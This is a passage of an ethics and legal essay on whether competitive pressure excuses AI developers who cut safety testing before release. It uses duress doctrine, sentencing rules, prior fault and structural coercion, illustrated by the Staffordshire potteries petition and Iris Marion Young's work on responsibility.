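Although the legal defence fails, D's managers, or A's, may still deserve less blame. Duress normally leads to an acquittal, but they could ask only for mitigation. A critic could object that the legal limits on duress are also moral limits. Perhaps courts require a threat of death or serious injury because people who give in to lesser threats should have resisted. Finkelstein's assumption that criminal law tends to reflect ordinary morality gives this objection some support.

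Some of the limits have practical reasons, though. A court can't easily check a story about a vague threat from years ago, and Stephen's worry about gangs has little to do with how much a frightened person deserves blame. Agule suggests there may be good practical reasons to confine the legal defence to threats of unlawful force, but doubts that the moral defence should be so narrow. *Excuse, justification and collapse* likewise holds that the law should recognise more excuses than it does. LaFave and Scott, in a passage Finkelstein cites, thought it wrong in principle to require a threat of death or serious injury, and would have counted threats to property or reputation.

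Courts also take account of pressure when they refuse the full defence. Dudley and Stephens served six months for murder. In the 1990s an international tribunal convicted Drazen Erdemovic, a soldier who had helped to shoot civilians near Srebrenica after a threat to his life. Its judges ruled that duress was no complete defence to killing innocent people, but they counted the threat in his favour and sentenced him to five years. Stephen wanted to handle all duress this way, convicting the defendant and reducing the punishment. CULS's *James Fitzjames Stephen on duress* replies that the criminal law should assign blame accurately, and that a lighter sentence does not make up for an undeserved conviction. That is a good reply when the defendant deserves no blame, but a weaker one when the defendant deserves some, as A's managers do.

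The critic is right about one of the limits. Stephen's definition of necessity required that the harm done not be out of proportion to the harm avoided, and this requirement is hard to dismiss as merely a practical rule for courts. A decent shop owner might tell a lie if someone threatened to burn down the shop, but would hardly endanger a neighbour's life. LaFave and Scott also compared harms, so although they were willing to count threats to property, their view would not excuse someone who risked lives to protect property.

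On this measure, A's managers can claim very little mitigation, because they put strangers at risk of serious injury to avoid a loss that the company could probably have survived. How much D's managers can claim depends on which tests they left out. The threat of closure would be a substantial mitigation if those tests checked whether the model gave accurate answers about train times, but it would count for almost nothing if they checked whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

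## How the law treats economic pressure

A's and D's managers feared financial loss, which the criminal defence of duress does not cover. The contract law doctrine of economic duress does, and it lets a party escape an agreement obtained by illegitimate economic pressure. A developer might hope to use the same reasoning, because courts accept under this doctrine that fear for a business can leave someone with no reasonable choice.

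### Setting a contract aside

The judges in the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021) agreed that a party claiming economic duress must prove three things:

1. The other side's threat or pressure was illegitimate.
2. The pressure caused the party to enter into the contract.
3. The party had no reasonable alternative to giving in.

Suppose a supplier has agreed to deliver computer chips to a developer at a fixed price. Just before delivery, it refuses to hand them over unless the developer pays double. No other supplier has any, and a lawsuit would take too long, so the developer signs a new contract at the higher price. A court would probably let the developer set the new contract aside and recover the extra money, because the supplier had no right to break the first contract, its threat produced the second, and the developer had no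 other way to get the chips. The new contract stands until the developer chooses to set it aside, and the developer may lose that right if it waits too long.

Most hard bargaining falls short of duress. The classic example is *Pao On v Lau Yiu Long* (1979), a Privy Council appeal from Hong Kong. The Pao family had agreed to sell a company that owned an unfinished building. The buyer, Fu Chip, was an investment company that Lau Yiu Long and his brother controlled. It would pay in its own shares, valued at HK$2.50 each, and the Paos promised to keep 60% of them for about a year so that heavy selling would not depress the price. Lau agreed to buy those shares back at $2.50 when the year ended, which protected the Paos if the price fell but gave Lau the profit if it rose.

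When the Paos realised this, they refused to complete the sale unless Lau replaced the buy-back with a plain guarantee against a fall in the share price. Fu Chip could have sued them and would have had a strong case. But it had only just joined the stock exchange, and Lau feared that the public would lose confidence in it if the deal collapsed. He consulted his lawyers, decided that the guarantee carried little risk, and signed. The price then fell to 36 cents, and the Paos claimed about HK$5.4 million.

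Lau pleaded duress and lost. Lord Scarman wrote that there had been "commercial pressure, but no coercion". He thought it relevant whether the person claiming duress had protested, had an alternative such as a lawsuit, had received independent advice, and had later tried to escape the contract. Lau had signed without protest, with his own lawyers present, when he could have gone to court. As the price fell, he let the Paos keep believing the guarantee protected them.

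Lord Scarman's test was whether the pressure had overcome Lau's will so that he did not truly consent. *The Travails of Duress*, an article in a commercial law journal, calls this language "plausible-sounding but inscrutable" and argues that it conceals the judges' discretion. The criticism is fair, because someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint knows what he is doing, just as Lau did. The two cases differ in whether the other person was entitled to make the threat and whether there was another way out, and the three requirements of 2021 address both points directly.

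### When the threat is lawful

Times Travel had a more sympathetic case than Lau. It was a travel agent that sold almost nothing but flights between Britain and Pakistan, and Pakistan International Airlines was the only airline that flew them. Several agents said the airline owed them commission. In September 2012 the airline cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice that it would end their arrangement. Their contract allowed both steps, which would have put Times Travel out of business. The airline offered new terms but refused to let a Times Travel director take a draft away to show a lawyer. Times Travel then signed, giving up its claim to the unpaid commission.

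Nobody disputed that the threats had caused Times Travel to sign or that it had no reasonable alternative. It lost because the airline's pressure was not illegitimate. Lord Hodge, writing for the majority, explained that English courts had treated lawful threats as duress in two situations. In one, someone exploits their knowledge of a crime by the other party or a person close to that party. In the other, someone facing a legal claim uses reprehensible means to put the claimant in a weak position and make them drop the claim. The airline had used its bargaining power, but it honestly believed that it did not owe the commission. Mondaq's *Lawful act economic duress* quotes the majority's description of the airline's conduct as "hard-nosed commercial negotiation".

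Lord Burrows agreed with the result but proposed a different test. Under his test, the threat would have been illegitimate if the airline had deliberately made Times Travel more vulnerable and had also acted in bad faith, for example by demanding that it drop a claim the airline knew to be good. Times Travel failed on this test too, because the airline honestly believed it had a defence to the claim.

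The case is discouraging for D, the small developer three months from closure. Times Travel also faced closure, and the court still held it to its contract with the company that had threatened it. Neither D's rival nor B made any agreement with the developer it put under pressure, so a court would have nothing to set aside.

### An investor who demands an early release

Economic duress could help a developer, D, if somebody with power over it demanded an unsafe release. Suppose D's main investor has already promised it another $20 million but now refuses to pay unless D signs a new agreement to release its model after two weeks of testing. D could sue for the money, but it would go out of business before the case reached a judge, so it signs.

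D has a good argument for setting the new agreement aside, because the investor threatened to break an existing promise and D had no realistic alternative. Its argument would be stronger if it had protested at the time and acted quickly afterwards. If D took the money, said nothing and raised the matter only after an accident, a judge might conclude that it had accepted the bargain, as Lau had.

The argument is weaker if the investor had promised nothing and declines to invest more without an early release. Investors are usually free to keep their money, just as a large customer is usually free to take its business elsewhere. But some judges have also considered what the person making the threat demanded. vLex's *The Final Word On Lawful Act Duress* quotes Lord Scarman's comparison with blackmail, where the threat may be lawful, such as a threat to report a crime to the police, but the demand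 needs justifying. An investor can easily justify asking for a larger share of the company, but would struggle to justify asking D to expose strangers to a model that nobody had tested properly. D might still lose, because Lord Hodge stressed that judges do not decide in general what is morally acceptable in business.

If D wins and the court sets the agreement aside before the release, D no longer owes the investor an early release and can finish its tests. The doctrine then protects both D and the public, although D may still need to find money to survive.

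If D has already released the model and it has injured people, setting the agreement aside does not answer their claims against D. Economic duress protects the pressured party against the party who applied the pressure, because it would be unfair to let that party profit from its own threat. The injured people threatened nobody and had no part in the agreement. D might ask the investor to pay some of their compensation, and they may well blame the investor too, but the threat gives D no right to pass the harm on to them.

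If pressure can cancel D's promise to the investor, it may also reduce D's blame for keeping that promise, but this needs a separate argument. Whether the promise binds D depends largely on how the investor behaved, while D's blame for the injuries depends on what D risked and what else it could have done. D could have signed the agreement to get the money, kept testing, and defended itself in court when the investor complained.

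### Business pressure and punishment

A court that convicts someone may still take pressure into account when it chooses the sentence. The US Sentencing Commission writes guidelines for federal judges. Its policy statement 5K2.12, in force from 1987, let a judge go below the usual range for someone who had acted under serious coercion that fell short of a full defence. But the original wording, given in the Commission's *Coercion and Duress* (2001), ruled out a lower sentence for "economic pressures upon a trade or business".

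Under the same statement, coercion would ordinarily be serious enough for a lower sentence if it involved a threat of physical injury, substantial damage to property or something similar, arising from another person's unlawful act or from a natural emergency. If a criminal threatened to burn down A's $200 million data centre unless its managers committed an offence, the threat could reduce their sentence, but an expected loss of $200 million in sales to B could not. The Commission therefore considered the source of the danger as well as the size of the loss, and it made no allowance for losses caused by ordinary competition.

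The version printed by the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2013) kept the exclusion and added that the reduction should depend on whether the defendant's actions were proportionate to the coercion. Even a manager acting under a real threat of arson would therefore get a smaller reduction after endangering many people than after falsifying a minor report.

In November 2025, the Commission removed most such grounds for departing from the usual range, including this policy statement. Federal judges still consider a defendant's circumstances under the general sentencing statute, which does not specifically mention business pressure. A's managers could therefore ask for leniency without facing an express rule against it, but the change did not entitle them to it.

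These rules concerned A's managers, not the company. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* has a separate chapter for companies and explains that a company is generally liable for crimes its agents commit. Leniency towards a frightened manager would not by itself reduce the company's fine.

European judges have rejected a similar plea from companies. In 2002 the European Union's Court of First Instance decided several cases about a cartel in district-heating pipes. Some of the firms said ABB, the largest producer, had pressed them into joining. The court answered that they could have reported the pressure to the authorities instead of taking part. Their plea was stronger than A's, because they said a powerful competitor had pressed them to do what the European Commission later fined them for.

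### Whether a developer has anyone to report to

The court's answer works less well for A, because B may not have broken any law. If a statute required eight weeks of testing, A could report B and ask the regulator to act before the release. Without such a statute, A could lobby for one, but it would be very unlikely to get it within six weeks.

A might instead try to agree with its rivals that they will all test for eight weeks, but that carries its own legal risk. Six days after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable. They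 did not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

The suit gives a developer some reason to be wary of private agreements, which makes its complaint about being trapped more believable. But antitrust law does not stop A from finishing its own tests. A can decide alone to wait six weeks and can publicly ask lawmakers to make B do the same, though it may not have a quick and lawful way to avoid the cost of waiting.

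### Why judges might be stricter than moral critics

The rules are strict partly because claims of business pressure are hard to prove. A company that says it would have collapsed holds most of the evidence, and its forecasts may be self-serving. Yet courts often examine such claims, and in Times Travel's case everyone accepted that the agent would have gone out of business. This difficulty justifies demanding good records from A, but it can't fully explain a rule under which business pressure doesn't count even when the evidence is clear.

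Deterrence is a better reason not to reduce fines for companies under competitive pressure. Suppose that cutting its safety tests saves company A $200 million, that the fine for doing so is $500 million, and that A has a 50% chance of being caught. The expected fine is $250 million, so breaking the law doesn't pay. If judges halved the fine because of competitive pressure, the expected fine would fall to $125 million, and breaking the law would pay. The discount would also go to the companies that most need deterring, because they have the most to gain from cutting their tests.

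Judges might also worry that every company could make the same plea. Nearly all businesses have competitors, so the reduced penalty would become the normal one, and companies that lost money by obeying the law would see their rivals get lighter penalties for breaking it. A court could limit the discount to companies close to ruin, which would include D and exclude A. But then the companies with the least money to compensate their victims would also face the lightest penalties.

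A claimant can even use competitive pressure as evidence against a company. In its 2026 complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleged that an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" drove the harms it attributed to ChatGPT. This is only an allegation, but it shows the risk for A's managers. If they tell a court that they cut the tests because B was about to release, the court may conclude that they knowingly put sales ahead of safety.

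The law's reasons for being strict carry less weight outside a courtroom. A friend of D's managers who had seen the company's accounts would not share a court's difficulty in establishing the facts, and would not need to deter other companies. A plea can also be morally sound even if many people could make it, since everyone in a burning theatre may have the same excuse for pushing.

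## Pressure that the developer helped to create

Someone who sets a theatre on fire has a weaker excuse than everyone else for pushing people to get out. An agent has prior fault when it is responsible for being in the situation it now pleads as a defence. If Developer A helped to start the race it complains about, the people its model injured could say that its managers deserve no sympathy for pressure they helped to create.

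### How someone can lose the defence of duress

Suppose a man joins a gang of robbers knowing that its leader beats members who refuse orders. The leader later threatens to break his legs unless he robs a shop. Many reasonably firm people would give in, but the man knew of this risk when he joined.

*Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (Robinson, 1985) explains how section 2.09(2) of the Model Penal Code treats such cases. The man loses the defence of duress completely if he was reckless, meaning he knew he was likely to face coercion and took the risk anyway. If he was only negligent, meaning he should have noticed the risk but didn't, he loses it only for crimes for which negligence is enough, so he would keep it for robbery, which requires intent.

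English law is harder on people who were merely careless. Aytach Hasan, a driver for an escort agency, said that a violent drug dealer had forced him to commit a burglary. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction, partly because the trial judge had not told the jury to consider whether Hasan foresaw being made to commit this type of crime. The House of Lords restored the conviction. According to the student case summary *R v Hasan*, Lord Bingham held that people who choose to associate with criminals lose the defence of duress if they knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that those criminals might force them to do something. He wanted the law to discourage such associations.

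Baroness Hale, who also heard the case, was concerned about women whose violent partners force them into crime. An article in Family Law called it regrettable that her colleagues had not addressed this. A woman who stays with a violent man may foresee his threats, but the threats are his fault, so foreseeing pressure is different from being to blame for it.

Lord Bingham's reasoning about gangs also fits developers poorly. Society loses nothing when people stay out of gangs, but starting an AI company is lawful and may do some good. A developer that foresaw the race is at fault only if it lacked a good enough reason for what it did or failed to prepare for a danger it could see coming.

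### Blaming the earlier act instead

Robinson thinks it is a mistake to take the defence away. He imagines someone who starts a forest fire to have a reason to burn an enemy's farm as a firebreak. Once the fire threatens a town, burning the farm is the right thing for anyone to do. If the law denied the arsonist a justification, he would have less reason to save the town, and the farm's owner could lawfully stop him. Robinson would let him keep the justification for the firebreak but hold him liable for starting the fire to destroy the farm.

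Robinson treats excuses in the same way. In another of his examples, a car mechanic knows that her accelerator has been sticking but takes the car out on an open road. The accelerator jams, and she kills four children who are crossing. By then she could not avoid them, but her blame depends on what she knew when she set out, and setting out was reckless or at least negligent.

*Causing the Conditions of One's Defense* (Alexander, 2013) likewise sees no puzzle here. If we judge people separately for each act, someone can be culpable for an earlier act and blameless for a later one. *Exculpation as Inculpation* (Christopher, 2017) reports that most criminal theorists take this approach, whereas the law mostly bars the defence because the defendant has "unclean hands".

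The theorists are right about justifications. If rushing a release led to the least total harm, the public would want that outcome no matter who had started the race. Rushing would then be right even for the developer that started it, though that developer would still be to blame for the race.

Excuses are more difficult. Robinson argues that an excusing condition has the same effect however it arose. This is convincing for the mechanic, who had no choice left, but A's managers did have one. On Fletcher's theory, their excuse depends on how much we can fairly expect them to give up, and we expect more from people who created the danger. A camper who carelessly starts a fire should take greater risks to put it out than a passing stranger. Similarly, a developer that wrongly sped up the race should accept a larger loss before it cuts its tests. It therefore loses some of its excuse for the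 release, and it also deserves blame for its earlier conduct.

The developer committed two wrongs, so blaming it for both does not count one fault twice. It made the race more dangerous for everyone, and later it put particular people at risk to avoid a loss it ought to have borne.

### Founding a company while expecting a race

OpenAI's founders expected competition from the start. In May 2015, months before the company existed, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email that people would almost certainly develop advanced AI anyway, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first.

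Anthropic's founders had a similar reason. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that they sincerely believed the world would be better off if the people building the most capable AI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. If they were right, they were justified in entering the field, and they are not at fault merely because they then faced competitors. Robinson similarly allows a defence for the earlier act, for example if someone forced the person to start the fire.

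A founder with good reasons for entering the race still has to prepare for it. Robinson discusses a man with epilepsy who fails to take his medicine and injures two people during a seizure in a lift. The man is to blame for skipping the medicine if he knew a seizure might hurt someone, even though he isn't to blame for having epilepsy. A developer that expects a race and promises eight weeks of testing should likewise keep enough money in reserve to survive a six-week delay.

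Robinson also points out that people can risk being threatened without risking being forced to hurt anyone. Someone may walk into danger to help a relative held hostage without expecting to be made to commit a robbery. A founder might expect fierce competition without expecting to cut safety tests. Anthropic could not say this about its recent decisions, because its 2025 framework already contained an exception that applied if rivals were careless.

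### Releasing first

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, just over two months later. OpenAI has long argued that early releases give society time to adapt and show the company how people use its models. This is a reason to release models gradually, but it does not justify releasing one before its tests are complete.

Every company that makes a good product puts pressure on its competitors. If A had tested its previous model for a full eight weeks and still released it first, B might have felt pressure to move faster, but A would have done nothing wrong. Amodei's admission that being ahead speeds up the whole field is therefore not, by itself, an admission of fault.

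But suppose A cut its tests to five weeks last year, B responded by cutting its own to three, and A now cites B's haste as its reason for testing for only two weeks. A could have predicted that B would respond, even if it never meant to start a race. A is partly to blame for B's haste, so that haste does little to excuse A.

### Taking money that requires fast growth

A developer can also make waiting more expensive for itself. Anthropic's deals for computing power, which Amodei defended as ordinary business, presumably depend on very rapid sales growth.

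Suppose a six-week delay would cost A $200 million in lost sales. A then takes an investment and agrees to pay the investor $1 billion if it misses a revenue target, which it would miss if it delayed. Waiting now costs A $1.2 billion. Competition accounts for $200 million of that, and A chose to risk the other $1 billion. A could still defend that choice if it needed the money to pay for safety work and nobody offered better terms. If it wanted the money only to grow faster, it should bear the extra cost itself.

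Developers can sometimes delay the money instead of the tests, as OpenAI did when it postponed its share sale.

### Opposing rules that would have bound everyone

In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author that the federal government should set such rules, because differing state laws would hold back innovation. California's governor vetoed the bill the following month.

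Anthropic's record is mixed, since it supported California's later AI safety law but, as Amodei accepted, could have handled the leaked draft bill better.

Of the four acts, opposing common rules can weaken a later plea of competitive pressure the most. If A lobbied against a law that would have required everyone to test for eight weeks, it can hardly complain that B didn't have to wait, because the law would have let A finish its tests without falling behind.

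Still, opposing a particular bill is not always a fault. The bill may have been badly written, and it may have failed for reasons unrelated to A. An honest opponent would have backed a workable alternative and kept pressing for it after the first bill failed. A company that says it prefers federal rules, then opposes those too, has helped to keep the market as it is.

### Zarkesh's letter

In an open letter published on 26 November 2026 and updated on 1 December, Shaya Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's belief in its own carefulness helped to speed up the AI race. In his view, people who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have a strong altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and they then find it easier to compromise on safety to stay ahead. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing the letter.

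According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, then adopted a strategy of staying near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to think it desirable to push towards AI that improves its own successors. Zarkesh gives two examples of Anthropic abandoning safety policies because of competition. It removed its promise to pause alone, and it reversed a decision to drop zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not store customers' data.

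He thinks Anthropic accelerated the race by advancing the frontier and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. It also helped Chinese developers, who could train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. He adds that Anthropic's hostile view of competitors and of China has hindered cooperation. Anthropic justifies its speed partly by its distrust of others, so "the more charitable Anthropic becomes" towards its competitors, the harder that speed is to defend.

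Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its alignment research, its work on regulation, the outside evaluators, the delay to its next model's pretraining, and its decision to move many researchers from capabilities to safety. He still finds it hard to justify the company's net effect on the world.

Faisal (2026), citing Business Insider, reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that Anthropic declined to comment. Amodei's earlier defence of the "race to the top" is an answer to part of the letter.

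Zarkesh saw Anthropic from inside and admits that he did not recognise the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left, which makes him a useful witness to how people there thought. He is less able to judge how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic, since they were already competing with each other. The Chinese developers who copied Anthropic's models also bear some responsibility for doing so.

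If he is right about the acceleration, Anthropic could not easily claim that it was unforeseeable, because the company once planned to avoid accelerating the frontier and so must have known that it could. Whether Anthropic was at fault would then depend on whether its reasons for changing course were good enough.

His point about distrust also affects the lesser-harm argument, which depends on how dangerous B's model is. Managers who need to see B as reckless may overestimate that danger. They could be sincere and still at fault, because they should have known they wanted the higher estimate to be true.

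According to Faisal, Zarkesh wants Amodei and Altman to talk to each other directly. He also praises OpenAI for publishing closely guarded figures on how well its models predict text, which he sees as a possible basis for a shared limit on the pace of development. He acknowledges that OpenAI may favour that measure because it suits its competitive position. Even so, a developer that refuses such offers without seriously considering them adds to the pressure it may later cite as an excuse.

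### Founders, late entrants and employees

A founder who enters before there is a race has the most influence over whether one begins, but can only guess how bad it will become. A founder who had good reasons and kept money in reserve may not be at fault for entering. The founder's responsibility grows with each later decision to release early, take on obligations or fight regulation, because by then the effects on rivals are easier to see.

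D, the small developer three months from closure, was a late entrant. It did not start the race, and its arrival may have made little difference to companies many times its size, but it could see what it was joining. If D raised only enough money to test its models for two weeks, it was careless from the beginning, and its approaching closure earns it less sympathy. If it budgeted for eight weeks and lost the money when an investor broke a promise, it keeps whatever mitigation it had. D also needs a better reason for entering than the first careful company did, because it can't claim that the field has no careful developers.

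An engineer who joined A last year did not create the market and probably had no say over the release date. The engineer is responsible for their own conduct, such as signing a test report they knew to be false, but not for A's decision years earlier to lobby against a law. A senior manager who joined on the same day and then approved the early release is responsible for much more, because that manager took over the power to decide and could have asked before accepting the job whether A would ever wait for its tests.

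Staff who learn what their company is doing can leave, as Zarkesh did. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when another Anthropic researcher resigned in September, key staff members who stayed at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. People who stay after saying this can't plead ignorance of the danger. But staying is not wrong in itself, because an engineer inside the company may be able to insist on a test that a replacement would skip. How much blame those who stay deserve depends on how they use their position and how much they would risk by refusing an order.

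## Pressure from a market in which nobody makes a threat

Suppose Developer A did nothing to speed up the race. It entered the field for good reasons, kept money in reserve and supported rules that would have bound everyone. A could still lose customers to B's release, even though B has demanded nothing from A. A might then plead structural coercion, which is pressure that no one intends or threatens but that leaves an agent no acceptable alternative. Philosophers disagree about whether this is coercion.

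### Whether coercion needs a coercer

Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what someone does. People who do wrong under coercion are normally not blameworthy, or at least less so. Scott Anderson writes on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians that most accounts of coercion centre on a threat to do something bad to people unless they do what the coercer wants.

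Robert Nozick's 1969 essay set the pattern for much of the modern debate about coercion, according to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*. Philosophers since then have mostly compared the victim's situation after the threat with a baseline. Nozick's baseline is the normal course of events, so people threaten you when they propose to make the result of something you might do worse than usual. A robber who says "your money or your life" makes keeping your money far more dangerous than usual. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) explains Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises prices also leaves customers worse off than before, but is only making them a poorer offer.

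Alan Wertheimer's 1987 account uses a moral baseline, under which a threat leaves people worse off than they would be if others treated them as they should. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he also thought different baselines suit different purposes.

B did not coerce A on either account. Its release meant that A would lose more by waiting, but B would have released its model whatever A did. If B wrongly skipped its own tests, A has a reasonable complaint under Wertheimer's baseline, because A is worse off than if B had behaved properly. That would be unfair competition, but B made no threat, because it attached no condition to its release.

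G. A. Cohen thought that a structure can force people even when nobody threatens them. In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality*, he observes that the law lets everyone refuse to work for others, but only some people can live without such work. The rest can turn down any particular employer, but "a structure generated by a history of market transactions" forces them to work for someone or other.

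Cohen seems right that a person can be forced to act without being threatened. A storm can force a captain to throw cargo overboard, and English courts accept that a dangerous situation can amount to duress. So A's plea does not fail merely because B made no threat. But Cohen's workers may go hungry without a wage, and most of the harm from taking the job falls on them. A feared a loss it could probably survive, and its response put strangers in danger.

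Cohen also argued that any one worker might escape by starting a small business, although the working class as a whole could not. Developers are in the opposite position, because they could all test for eight weeks without anyone falling behind, but a developer that does so alone may lose customers. A common rule could therefore relieve the pressure.

The idea of coercion can be stretched too far. In 1923 the American law professor Robert Hale counted the power to withhold something as coercion, so employers coerce workers by withholding wages, and workers coerce employers by withholding labour. On that view, A's customers coerce it whenever they might buy from B. But every bakery has customers who might go elsewhere, and that does not excuse a baker who sells bad bread. Hale meant the word as a description, not a criticism.

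### Marx on the individual capitalist

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx applied the idea of structural force to factory owners as well as workers. He argued that capital disregards workers' health unless society compels it to do otherwise, whether individual owners are kind or cruel. Competition subjects owners to "external coercive laws having power over every individual capitalist". An owner who shortened the working day out of kindness would have to compete with rivals who had not.

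In the book's preface, Marx writes that he treats capitalists only as representatives of economic categories and class interests. He says his approach is less able than any other to make an individual "responsible for relations whose creature he socially remains".

A can still be responsible for what it does, because the preface is about relations, such as the existence of a competitive market, and an owner can be responsible for his acts in a market he did not create. Marx himself was harsh on factory owners. In one note he describes boys of 12 who worked in a glassworks until two in the morning and slept there until five, then imagines their employer reeling home from his club, drunk on port.

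### The pottery manufacturers' petition

Marx supported his claim about competition with a petition from 26 firms that owned large potteries in Staffordshire, among them Josiah Wedgwood & Sons. The firms asked the government for "some legislative enactment" on child labour.

About 11,000 people under 18 worked in the potteries, including 4,500 between 8 and 12, according to Hansard's *Bill 55 Second Reading*, the record of a Commons debate in June 1864. They worked eleven or twelve hours a day under the best masters and up to fourteen under the worst. Boys turned the potters' wheels and carried moulds of wet clay into heated drying rooms called stoves. According to Hansard, Lord Shaftesbury told the House of Lords in July 1863 that an investigator had measured 148°F (64°C) in one of these stoves.

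The firms admitted that this work stunted children's growth and often led to consumption and deformed spines. They wrote that they regretted these evils but that no agreement among manufacturers could prevent them. Henry Bruce, the minister who introduced the resulting bill, told MPs that the reason given in the petition was that only some employers would consent. Marx added that competition was the cause. His explanation is plausible, since employers who stayed out of an agreement could have undercut the rest.

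The magazine Once a Week confirmed in September 1863 that 26 of the principal firms in a district with about 180 potteries had written to the Home Secretary. Marx dated the petition to the beginning of that year. It may be older, because Bruce said it asked for a commission of inquiry, and one was already at work when that year began.

Besides competition, the firms had trouble with their adult potters, who employed many of the boys themselves. These men often missed Monday and Tuesday, then kept the children late to make up the time. *Once a Week* reported that the firms could not control the men without the law's help. The government's commissioners found that manufacturers also feared that trying to do so would cause unrest and delay orders.

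The Spectator reported that the Commons gave the bill its second reading without a vote. The bill extended the Factory Acts to the potteries, including the half-time system, under which younger children divided their time between work and school. Local MPs said the manufacturers would have preferred a ban on employing children under ten, but the bill became binding law that year with the half-time system in it.

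The petition is good evidence that the firms felt trapped, because they asked for limits on their own businesses and invited officials to inspect them. Bruce thought it might be the first time employers had started such a campaign. Amodei's call in September 2026 for a slower pace resembles the petition, since he too asked for limits that would bind his own company and its rivals.

### Young on managers who plead competition

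The philosopher Iris Marion Young considered the same plea in the modern clothing industry. Large retailers seldom own the factories that make their clothes. Young (2005) reports in *Responsibility and Global Justice* that J.C. Penney alone had contracts with over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries, and small subcontractors in poor countries often operate close to insolvency.

Young calls the result structural injustice. Many people and institutions pursue their own goals within accepted rules, and together they expose large groups to domination or deprivation while others gain power or wealth. This differs from one person's wrongdoing or a deliberately repressive policy because nobody has to intend the outcome.

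Factory managers say that competitors constantly try to undercut them, and that they cannot afford better ventilation or time off for their workers. Young thinks they can often plausibly ask for mitigation on these grounds. Yet she writes that managers who put productivity above workers' health "certainly should be held responsible" for the harm, in the sense that involves blame. So in her view competition may reduce a manager's guilt without removing it.

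Young separates two kinds of responsibility. The first is liability, which applies to someone who caused a harm voluntarily and knew enough about the situation. Its purpose is usually to blame that person or demand compensation for past harm. The second comes from social connection and mainly concerns the future. Everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process should work with others to change it, and those with more power to influence it have more responsibility. A shopper who buys a shirt is not to blame for a blocked fire exit in the factory that made it, but should help change the industry.

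Developer A's position is much closer to the factory manager's than to the shopper's. Investigators can trace the accident to a fault in A's model and ask whether the missing tests would have found it, so liability is well suited to this kind of case. The speed of the whole race is harder to trace to anyone. Customers, investors, chip makers and governments all contribute to it, and Young's forward-looking responsibility fits them better than blame does.

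*Why the Social Connection Model Fails* objects that merely taking part in a process does not create such a responsibility, and that it matters more whether someone causes the injustice, benefits from it or can put it right. By that standard, a person who used A's chatbot once may not have the responsibility. A frontier developer has a forward-looking responsibility on either view, because it contributes to the race, profits from it and can influence it.

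### The structural defence for an AI developer

Some commentators already explain the AI race in structural terms. A 2025 essay by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, argued that incentives had overwhelmed moral restraint at AI companies. It quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as saying that "companies are doing what companies do", which is to try to maximise their revenue. But wanting more revenue is a motive, and a company can have that motive and still be free to wait. A's defence needs a stronger argument:

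1. Customers and investors leave developers that release late.
2. Nobody designed this situation, and A cannot change it alone.
3. A therefore had no acceptable alternative to cutting its tests.
4. So A is not to blame for the accident.

The first two steps may well be true, but they do not establish the third, because a developer with few options still has some. Once a Week reported that several potteries had improved conditions before Parliament acted. Some had better ventilation, or enough moulds that boys did not have to enter the stoves so often, and one new kind of stove could be loaded from outside. Bruce told MPs that potteries in Glasgow and Newcastle had replaced some of the children's work with machinery. A could similarly have released its model to a limited group while it finished the tests.

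A can reply that a robbery victim also has options, since the victim can refuse and be shot. On this view, an option counts only if it was acceptable, and smaller potteries said they could not afford machines. The reply is fair, and it might help D, the developer three months from closure, which tried the alternatives and failed. But A has to show that each alternative was unacceptable, which is harder to show when two of its ten main rivals still test for eight weeks. Whether a loss is acceptable also depends, as with duress, on how much danger A imposed on others to avoid it.

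The claim that A cannot change the market alone is also less convincing if A is a powerful company. Young describes the factory managers as small actors with relatively little power, and she distinguishes between governments by their power too. In her view, some poor countries can say with some justification that competition for investment keeps them from enforcing labour standards, whereas American governments have no excuse. A frontier developer is more like the large retailer than the subcontractor. It decides when to release its models and what to tell lawmakers, and those decisions make up much of what its rivals call market pressure. A's power matters even if A did nothing wrong in the past, because A can still use its influence now.

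A's best answer is that a powerful company may still be unable to set the terms of competition. Wedgwood was a famous firm and still asked Parliament for help. Private agreements can also go wrong. Marx reports that mill owners in Blackburn agreed to shorten working hours for a fixed period ending in November 1871. The wealthier firms used the lower output to expand at the expense of the smaller ones. The smaller firms' owners then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money for it.

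These cases show that a leading company may be unable to solve the problem alone. But the pottery firms used their standing to ask for a law, and they got one. A developer that blames the market but never asks for a common rule has not used its power. Even a developer that does ask must still decide what to release in the meantime, and a petition to Congress would not have made A's model safer for the people it injured.

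If A's defence succeeds, B could use it too, because A's early release is part of the pressure on B. Investors could point to clients who want higher returns, and business customers could point to their own competitors. The people A's model injured might then have nobody to hold responsible, because everyone involved would have an excuse.

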